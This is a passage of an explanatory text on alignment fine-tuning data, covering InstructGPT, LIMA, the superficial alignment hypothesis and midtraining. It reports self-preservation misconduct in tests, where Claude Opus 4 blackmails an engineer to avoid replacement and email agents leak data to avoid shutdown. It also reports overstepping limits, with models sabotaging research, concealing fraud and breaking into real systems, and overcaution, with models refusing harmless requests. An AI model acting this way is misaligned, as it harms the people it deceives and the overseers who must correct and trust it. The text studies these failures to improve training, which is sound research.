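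- User-based prompts were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. Another contractor first reduced the applications to vague descriptions to keep them anonymous.

OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it for testing in early 2021. People then typed their own instructions into it, and OpenAI added some of these to the dataset. These came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on their prompts.

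Real prompts often leave the task unstated. A user who wants a story about a wise frog may ask for one, paste in two frog stories as samples, or write only "There once was a wise frog named Julius". The contractors had to infer what the user wanted, or skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. They also had to consider things the user had not mentioned, such as whether the answer was true or could cause harm. In its instructions for judging answers, OpenAI reminded them that "the president" does not necessarily mean the president of the United States. But the contractors could not see who had written a prompt or why, so a demonstration might answer a question the user had not meant to ask.

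OpenAI trained the contractors before they started and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When ranking model outputs, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 points. OpenAI's researchers had agreed about as often in an earlier summarization project, although the contractors judged a wider range of tasks. A separate group of contractors who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made people more consistent. These figures cover only ranking, and people who rank answers alike may still write quite different ones.

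The contractors' rankings also influenced the model that OpenAI trained on their demonstrations. After the 16 passes of SFT, OpenAI used scores from a reward model trained on the rankings to choose which version to keep. Ouyang and colleagues found that these scores predicted people's preferences better than the loss did.

### Checking the answers

To keep answers consistent across many writers, developers usually start with a shared document. *Writing great instructions*, a guide from the training-data supplier Mercor, lists the common components of such a document, including background, task guidelines, a style guide, a grading rubric, examples and answers to frequent questions. Mercor expects the document to change during a project, and OpenAI amended its instructions when contractors found them confusing or inconsistent. These changes improve later answers, but demonstrations from different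 months may then follow different rules.

Many projects add a review by someone other than the writer. Contributors to the *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection for instruction tuning, checked that examples had clear instructions, correct answers in full sentences and no spelling mistakes. They gave good examples a thumbs-up and edited the others. The organisers encouraged them to add detail, because many answers were a single word. They also banned model-written text from original contributions.

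Longer tasks need closer review, because one mistake can spoil an hour of work. *VeriWeb* (2025) describes human demonstrations of web research that usually took one to two hours each. Two independent teams of two people reviewed every demonstration, and the original writer then revised it based on their comments. The demonstrations were for a benchmark, a standard test of models, but the procedure would also suit training data.

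Reviewing every example takes a lot of work, so some developers check a sample. For *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on model-written tasks, the checkers first marked a small shared set of examples to check that they applied the same standards. Five people then inspected 100 open-ended tasks drawn at random from the final SFT data. They approved 98% of the tasks and 96% of the grading rubrics. A sample of this size can rule out widespread problems, but two rejected tasks in 100 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

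Meta's experience with *Llama 2* (2023) suggests that these checks are worth the effort. Its developers set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because many lacked variety and quality. They replaced them with 27,540 demonstrations commissioned from data vendors, and the results improved notably. Reviewers approved, edited or dropped answers according to written guidelines. Models trained on data from different vendors still performed markedly differently, so hiring a professional supplier did not guarantee quality. The developers also compared 180 human answers with answers from their fine-tuned model and found the model's were often competitive. They then moved more human effort from writing answers to comparing them.

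Checking answers one by one does not show whether the whole set is balanced. If hundreds of prompts ask for nearly the same thing, the model gets far more practice at that task than at others. OpenAI removed prompts from InstructGPT's data that shared a long opening with another prompt, and it accepted no more than about 200 from any one user or organisation. It also removed personal information from the training prompts. It kept each customer's prompts entirely in either the training or the test data, because otherwise the model could have scored well by learning the habits of particular customers.

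The balance between topics also affects how a model behaves. Meta found that its Llama 2 chat models refused harmless requests more often as the share of safety data in their training rose. Wrongful refusals stayed below 0.1% for ordinary prompts but rose from 15% to 27% for harmless prompts that contained alarming words. One model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it mistook the name for that of a drug.

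### Whose values the examples express

A reviewer can tell whether an answer follows the guidelines, but the developer chooses the guidelines. For example, the PALMS position on health opposes "non-conventional medicines" as scientific alternatives to medical treatment, and a footnote includes traditional herbal medicine in that term. A developer in a country where public hospitals offer herbal medicine might have written something different. Choosing the eight categories and giving them equal weight in the tests are also judgements about which harms matter most.

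Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions are "just according to one cultural lens", the one they felt able to model. They based these positions on US and international human rights law, and they add that powerful institutions largely shape US law and industry priorities. OpenAI also lists Western social movements, such as the US civil rights movement, among its influences. Both documents warn that setting one position for a large group risks marginalising minorities within it.

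Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, argue that the values of everyone involved matter, including the engineers, the writers and especially the people who rate the results. They point out that 74% of the PALMS raters were white and 77% were between 25 and 44 years old. They still consider this kind of fine-tuning useful, partly because models already have values from pretraining. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. When they had GPT-3 summarise part of Australia's firearms law, it produced warnings about lost freedom. Given a speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees to Germany, it produced an argument for limiting immigration. They chose the texts themselves and ran each test only three to five times, so the results illustrate such changes but do not show how often they happen.

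This bias in pretraining may also make some values harder to teach. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that their method works by drawing on text in GPT-3's pretraining data that already expresses the desired behaviour. If so, 80 examples might be enough to teach a position that is common in American writing, but too few to teach one from a culture with little text online.

InstructGPT had no comparable list of positions, so its values are harder to trace. Ouyang and colleagues describe the three groups they came from:

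- The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room.
- For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees' contacts.

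The contractors' preferences had a good deal in common. OpenAI split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. However, all the contractors in the test had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so it cannot show how well their preferences match those of other people.

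Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when an answer especially affects that minority. They also suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. But a model that suits one group may still affect people outside it, and someone would have to decide which groups to include.

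## How much a small set of examples can change

With only 80 examples, PALMS changed how GPT-3 answered questions about beauty, health and politics. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), may explain why so few were enough. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is one part of the range of text that the model can produce. A base model can imitate exam papers, forum arguments and patient explanations, and under this hypothesis fine-tuning mostly teaches it to give users the patient explanations. If so, Zhou and colleagues add, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

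The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining.
- Fine-tuning mainly changes the format and style of the model's answers.
- A small number of examples is enough to make that change.

Evidence that a few examples can change a model's behaviour may not show that they change only its style, or that they draw on what it learned in pretraining. A few examples might teach a model the name of a newly elected mayor, which is neither a matter of style nor something it learned in pretraining. A model may also have learned long division in pretraining and still need thousands of examples before it divides reliably. A better test score after fine-tuning does not show where the ability came from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that both SFT and RL can raise scores by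 making an existing ability more reliable or by extending what the model can do.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training or RL. They named the resulting model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

Three-quarters of the demonstrations came from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from a general instruction-tuning collection. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. For Stack Exchange, they chose highly rated answers and discarded any that were too short or too long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. In their own answers, they often acknowledged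 the question before answering it. The set came to about 750,000 tokens.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA did better than the same LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a model-written dataset. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

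The test prompts were not fully independent of the training prompts. Two groups of researchers wrote them separately, but the groups had been in close contact, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge led to some shared assumptions. Of the 50 graded prompts, 43 had a training example with a related format. The researchers therefore graded 13 more prompts without one, bringing the number of such prompts to 20, and rated 45% of the answers to those 20 as excellent and 20% as failures. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that LIMA could handle only the formats in its training examples.

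LIMA was at first trained only on single questions and answers, and it often lost track of longer exchanges. In ten test conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed. The researchers then added 30 example conversations to the training set and trained the model again from the base version. After this, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to follow a discussion from scratch, so this is good evidence that the model had largely acquired the ability in pretraining.

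### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out what made the dataset work, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different sets of examples. They used ChatGPT to grade the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of quality, one model was trained on 2,000 filtered answers from Stack Exchange and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on the filtered answers scored half a point higher. However, the filters selected for style and length as well as high ratings, so the test cannot separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of answers that sound like an assistant's.

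A test of variety compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The more varied Stack Exchange questions gave significantly better results, though the two websites differ in other ways.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, and the score stayed about the same. This is the result behind "less is more", but its scope is narrow because the extra examples came from the same website and the only measure was ChatGPT's rating of how helpful the answers were.

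In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that using more examples helped slightly. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using the better of two responses to each prompt. A reward model scored the fine-tuned model's responses at an average of 52.8 with 1,500 training prompts and 54.6 with 24,000. Scores also rose with the variety of the prompts, measured by their distinct word sequences, which supports the idea that near-duplicates add little.

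### What LIMA's tests left out

LIMA's training set contained only 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice, which the researchers answered with full or partial refusals that gave reasons. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to provide a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implied, as it was here. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate how often a model would do harm in use, and the comparison with GPT-4 did not measure safety separately.

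*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that safety needed more than 13 examples, though still not very many. With only a general set of 20,000 training examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models substantially less harmful, but adding too many made them overly cautious, as with Llama 2.

Zhou and colleagues also did not test LIMA on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results cannot show whether it was good at difficult tasks. They acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky choice of words during random sampling could lead to a weak answer.

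### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the missing tests. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly according to a power law:

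$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and task. If it were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. Each added example helps less than the last, but the curve never levels off. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the curve can only hold over a limited range.

To see what was improving, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The training solutions broke each problem into smaller questions and put the final answer after a marker. The models had mostly learned this layout after 100 examples, and further examples helped little with it. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. The claim that a few examples are enough therefore holds for the form of a solution but not for its correctness.

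Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The first copy answered 14.7% of new GSM8K problems correctly and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second copy's less than 1% of the time, apparently favouring a conversational style over correct arithmetic. GPT-4o did prefer the specialised model on multi-step questions, but the result is a reason for caution about preference scores like LIMA's.

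These results don't show that the mathematical ability was new. More examples might have made an existing ability more reliable, and models that started out better at a task stayed ahead after fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore also tested knowledge that Llama 3 8B could not have acquired in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when its training data ended, and wrote questions such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023?" A model that had already been trained on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, but 100 facts are weak evidence against the hypothesis that models acquire their knowledge almost entirely in pretraining.

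Developers' practice fits these results better than it fits LIMA's dataset size. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives about 1 million prompts as a rough industry norm for instruction tuning. The essay credits LIMA with showing that a few examples can change a model substantially, but argues that such changes do not always extend to harder abilities. It still defends a broader version of the idea that most abilities come from pretraining. RL on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked solutions, which suggests that the model already had much of what it needed.

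The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that, for reasoning tasks, the structure and quality of worked solutions matter more than their number, and that adding examples can even reduce performance. The number of examples needed depends on the base model as well as the task, which may explain part of the disagreement. Recent models have probably seen more worked reasoning in pretraining than Llama 2 had.

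### Changing only the choice of words

Counting examples does not show what they changed, so the claim that fine-tuning changes mostly style needs a different kind of test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the structure of a language model. Many layers process the text so far and produce a list of numbers, $h$. A final layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to score every possible next token. The paper defines "superficial knowledge" as whatever a model can gain from changes to $W$ alone. Such changes affect which tokens the model chooses but not how the earlier layers process the text.

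They started with the base version of Llama 2 and trained only an adjustment to $W$, bringing the model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2's finished chat version. If the adjusted model behaved like the chat model in some respect, that part of the chat model's training could count as superficial. The table gives the results for the models with 7 billion parameters, including one trained on LIMA's examples. Higher is better for the first two measures and lower for the others.

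| Measure | Base model | Trained on LIMA's examples | Final layer adjusted | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to GSM8K problems | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The adjustment reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on the two safety measures. It also reproduced 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, averaged over models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On a question about the total price of some pastries, the adjusted model adopted the chat model's orderly layout and worked out the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat model gave the correct total of \$694.

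The difference between safety and mathematics makes sense, because to refuse a plainly harmful request a model mainly has to start its answer differently, while a correct sum depends on processing before the final layer. Chen and colleagues found the largest differences between the base and chat models in the first ten or so tokens. But the harmful questions in this test were direct, so a perfect score on them does not show that adjusting the final layer would be enough when a request hides its purpose, as in the example of the neighbour's dog.

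Training on LIMA's examples made the base model more harmful on both safety measures, and did the same to the 13-billion-parameter model. This is probably because nearly all of the 1,000 examples show an assistant doing what the user asked. A small set of examples can therefore teach a model to comply without teaching it when to refuse.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

*LIMA* leaves terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so critics and supporters have tested different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task, for someone who already has a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help:

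$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use them. A program that solved word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle both English and arithmetic. If a short program is enough once the model is available, the model must already contain most of the necessary information. The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available.

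Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits on it. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with instructions or worked examples. Others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored a small set of additional parameters.

The programs were often tiny. Without them, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. The largest model, Olmo 3 32B, solved 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, roughly the information in a short paragraph of plain text. A program about 275 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, raised its score only to 78.4%. These figures reconcile LIMA's results with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because they show that very little information can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points can require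 far more.

The researchers also compared the same model at different stages of training. For Olmo 3 7B with random parameters, no program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After the developers' own fine-tuning and RL, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little further difference. The later training therefore let much shorter programs reach the high scores that pretraining had made possible. Part of this improvement may come from familiarity, because the later training had included GSM8K's training problems.

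Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the experiments that led to it or the standard software it uses, so a short program may still have been hard to find. Their definition also requires a score for every answer. This is practical for the tasks in the main experiments, which were mathematics, translation and simple instructions, but honesty and good judgement are much harder to score. The researchers describe models as "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety.

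### Bringing out what the model can already do

If small sets of examples work by bringing out existing abilities, they should fail when those abilities are missing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that never learned to correct errors because it was pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions. Fine-tuning added this skill only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, which made it effectively more pretraining.

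An intermediate case is a model that has every skill a task requires but does not combine them. In *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), small models learned simple operations and then had to apply several in a row. Some could perform each operation reliably but did not improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After training on a modest number of demonstrations of the combined task, they could produce complete solutions, and RL then improved them substantially. Demonstrations can therefore help a model combine skills it already has, which is slightly more than selecting an existing behaviour.

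Even a few faulty demonstrations can be enough when RL follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight examples of how to lay out a solution. The sums in the examples were wrong (one gave 655 + 115 as 26). After RL on GSM8K, the model solved 69.3% of new problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% for a model first trained on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% for one without any SFT. The test accepted only answers in the right format, which probably explains much of the low score without SFT. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1%. The advantage over correct solutions is less certain, because eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and the study used one small model and one dataset.

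The number of examples can also be misleading when each one is long. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, which had already been through post-training, on 78 demonstrations of software development and research. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten agentic tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. But the demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples. They also closely resembled the test, covering the same two fields of work and using the same software tools. To illustrate the kind of request used, the paper describes building the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten test tasks. On other tests, without those tools, the fine-tuned model averaged 50.0% and the original 48.7%.

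Safety examples can likewise have a large effect on familiar kinds of request and a much less predictable effect on others. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety answer began with a standard refusal and then gave a reason. The model complied with only 2% of plainly harmful requests, but it also answered only about 40% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The researchers then removed the standard refusals from the same 256 answers and kept the reasons. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose to 6% on another, while the model now answered 60% to 71% of the harmless questions, including the one about the balloon.

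## What a model does where no example applies

People ask assistants for far more kinds of things than any set of demonstrations can include. Suppose requests vary in only five ways: 20 topics, 10 kinds of request (such as advice or a summary), 5 languages, 4 settings (such as a public chatbot or a coding tool) and 3 levels of ambiguity. This makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,000 combinations. A set of 13,000 demonstrations, about as many as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, could hold roughly one example of each. If the assistant only sometimes has tools, the number of combinations doubles to 24,000.

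Real examples also cluster. Ouyang and colleagues report that more than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English. If the same share of the 12,725 demonstration prompts was in English, at most about 510 were in other languages. In the illustration, the four languages other than English account for 9,600 combinations, so about 95% of those would have no example.

Coverage is the extent to which training examples represent the situations a model will meet. It does not have to be complete, because each training step also changes how the model responds to other prompts, but nobody has chosen or checked those other responses. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why they may turn out badly. The examples may cover too few situations, or they may fit several motives even in the situations they do cover. In long tasks, a model's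 own mistakes can also take it into situations that no expert's example contains.

### Habits that carried over to French and code

InstructGPT gave early reason to hope that a model can behave well where its training examples are sparse. Other languages and computer code made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data, yet it often followed instructions in French and answered questions about code. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed it a short program and asked what a list named C was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT answered the question, saying that the list stored values while the program ran, though the researchers considered this not quite correct. They concluded that the model had learned something general about following instructions.

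The evidence is informal, because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 also answered the question about the list roughly half the time, so InstructGPT had mainly become more reliable at using an ability that GPT-3 already had. French and code are common on the internet, so success with them is weak evidence about languages with little text online.

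Even in French, the habits did not all carry over equally well. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in another language. It had apparently learned to follow instructions more firmly than to answer in the user's language. Almost all of its training examples were in English, so they did little to teach it the second habit. Answers in other languages were also harder to check. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, but some contractors used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

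The unfamiliar look of a prompt is a poor guide to whether good behaviour will carry over to it. InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, but it accepted the false premise of the plain English question about eating socks after meditating. It also did worse when an instruction combined several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. To reduce the model's acceptance of false premises and its excessive hedging, Ouyang and colleagues proposed adversarial data collection, in which people search for the model's worst answers and developers add corrected versions to the training set. People can find gaps this way that a list of topics and languages would miss, but only if they think to look for them.

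### Falling back on pretraining

When later training has not settled what a model should do, the model may fall back on behaviour learned in pretraining, known as the pretraining prior. It might respond to an ordinary question by continuing the text as if it were a quiz. An AI agent in a crisis might behave like a character in a science fiction story, because that may be the closest text in its pretraining corpus.

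Anthropic came to this explanation after testing its Claude 4 models in 2025. In one test, described in the models' system card (a report on their abilities and risks), Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

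Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so more often if the emails implied that the new system had different values. Even when they stated that the new system shared its values and was more capable, it blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the 84% doesn't measure how often it would blackmail anyone in normal use. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In a separate version of the test, the same model's blackmail rate reached 96%.

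In its later investigation, Anthropic averaged results across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. One of the sabotage scenarios involved cancer research. Anthropic calls such tests honeypots. In them, the assistant has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system's work. In one blackmail run, the model's goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so if it were shut down, called blackmail an "ethical gray area", and decided to go ahead.

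Several observations led the researchers to blame a gap in the alignment data:

- The chats without tools that made up almost all of that data had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but the test scenarios required the model to read emails and act by itself.
- When the researchers ran a smaller version of the alignment training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have solved the problem.
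- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in the cancer research scenario when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Its rate of misconduct under its own name was lower but still quite high.
- Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, followed by ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misconduct. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

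Anthropic thinks the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. The chat examples had taught good behaviour to a character named Claude, and a different name weakened the connection to that character. The results with different names fit this account well, but they do not show where the bad behaviour came from. The stories show that fiction can change what a model does in these scenarios, but not that science fiction caused the original behaviour. Anthropic also found that misconduct continued to fall during RL, which counts against faulty rewards as the cause.

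If the gap lay in the settings rather than the requests, varying the settings more should help even if the requests stay the same. The researchers tested this on RL training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak. The original tasks had a brief system prompt or none. The researchers wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable. They also added definitions of tools that the assistant never needed, and left the users' messages unchanged.

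Mixing these tasks with the originals led to a "small but significant" increase in how quickly the model improved on the honeypot tests. This happened even though the new tasks still looked little like the tests, since a user was always present and the assistant never had to act on its own. However, the researchers changed the system prompts and added the tools at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much the unused tools contributed.

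Claude Opus 4 may offer another case of a gap in the training examples. Early versions were too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and some readily planned terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a relevant dataset. The problem largely disappeared after several rounds of changes, including restoring the dataset, but the other changes make it hard to know how much the missing examples mattered.

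According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. A perfect score on a known scenario is limited evidence of how a model will behave in others, especially for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models from several developers secretly altered code or helped conceal fraud in other simulations. Tests can also miss some kinds of situations. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

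### Examples that fit more than one rule

A model can learn the wrong rule even from plenty of examples if several rules would produce the same answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chats in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable food, because they favour American products, or just because they like how those cheeses taste.

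The researchers wrote two specifications that attributed the same preferences to different values, affordability in one and pro-American values in the other. They had a language model write a varied set of documents discussing each specification. They then trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the first set and another copy on the second. This step is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they used SFT to train both copies on exactly the same chats about cheese.

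The two models then behaved differently on subjects that the chats had not mentioned. The model trained on the documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other expressed more pro-American opinions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese chats, showed these values less strongly. The documents therefore determined which value the model took from the chats, and the chats made the model act on that value more.

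Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, with no tools.

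The table shows how often two Qwen models chose a harmful action. The middle column shows the results after fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without any midtraining.

| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with reasoning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining gave less of an advantage as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, with the midtraining documents held at 41 million tokens. With the largest sets, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, at least on tests of this difficulty.

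The wording of the specification also mattered. The researchers began with five rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length, one adding the reasons for each rule and the other adding more detailed rules. Both reduced misconduct compared with the five rules alone. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases after training on the original rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. A bare rule can apparently leave as much open to interpretation as a set of examples does.

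Baines and colleagues tested whether these effects would survive small flaws in the later training. They invented a world in which a model chooses a ship and crew for a trading voyage. The model could choose the cheapest crew, or it could follow a seven-clause charter and choose a crew that cost about 50% more on average. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then ran SFT on both copies with 8,192 examples in which the two approaches led to the same choice.

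On new cases where the approaches differed, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that clearly followed the opposite approach. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit 46% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of contrary examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. When the other examples are ambiguous, the few that distinguish between the approaches have a great deal of influence, so a few careless answers in an alignment dataset could matter far more than their share suggests.

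The change in the model's choices was also hard to detect by asking it about its values. The model trained on the charter could describe its clauses and endorsed them about equally often whether or not the fine-tuning set contained the contrary examples.

In another experiment, the same researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, this time with examples that always followed the charter, and then tested all seven. The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had trained on the documents. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of the two clauses with general descriptions.

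Because the charter is fictional, pretraining did not help the models with it. People have written about honesty and violence for centuries, so a model may extend rules about them to new cases more easily. The researchers also caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies. Even so, their results suggest that it is risky to rely on a written rule that no example demonstrates.

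Other tests of midtraining have given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations resembling the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, scores were similar whether the documents were about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. By contrast, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, showed traits from its training in unfamiliar situations too. The model was trained on the documents and then on chats demonstrating the same traits, which fits the finding by Baines and colleagues that demonstrations matter.

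### Harmless requests that sound harmful

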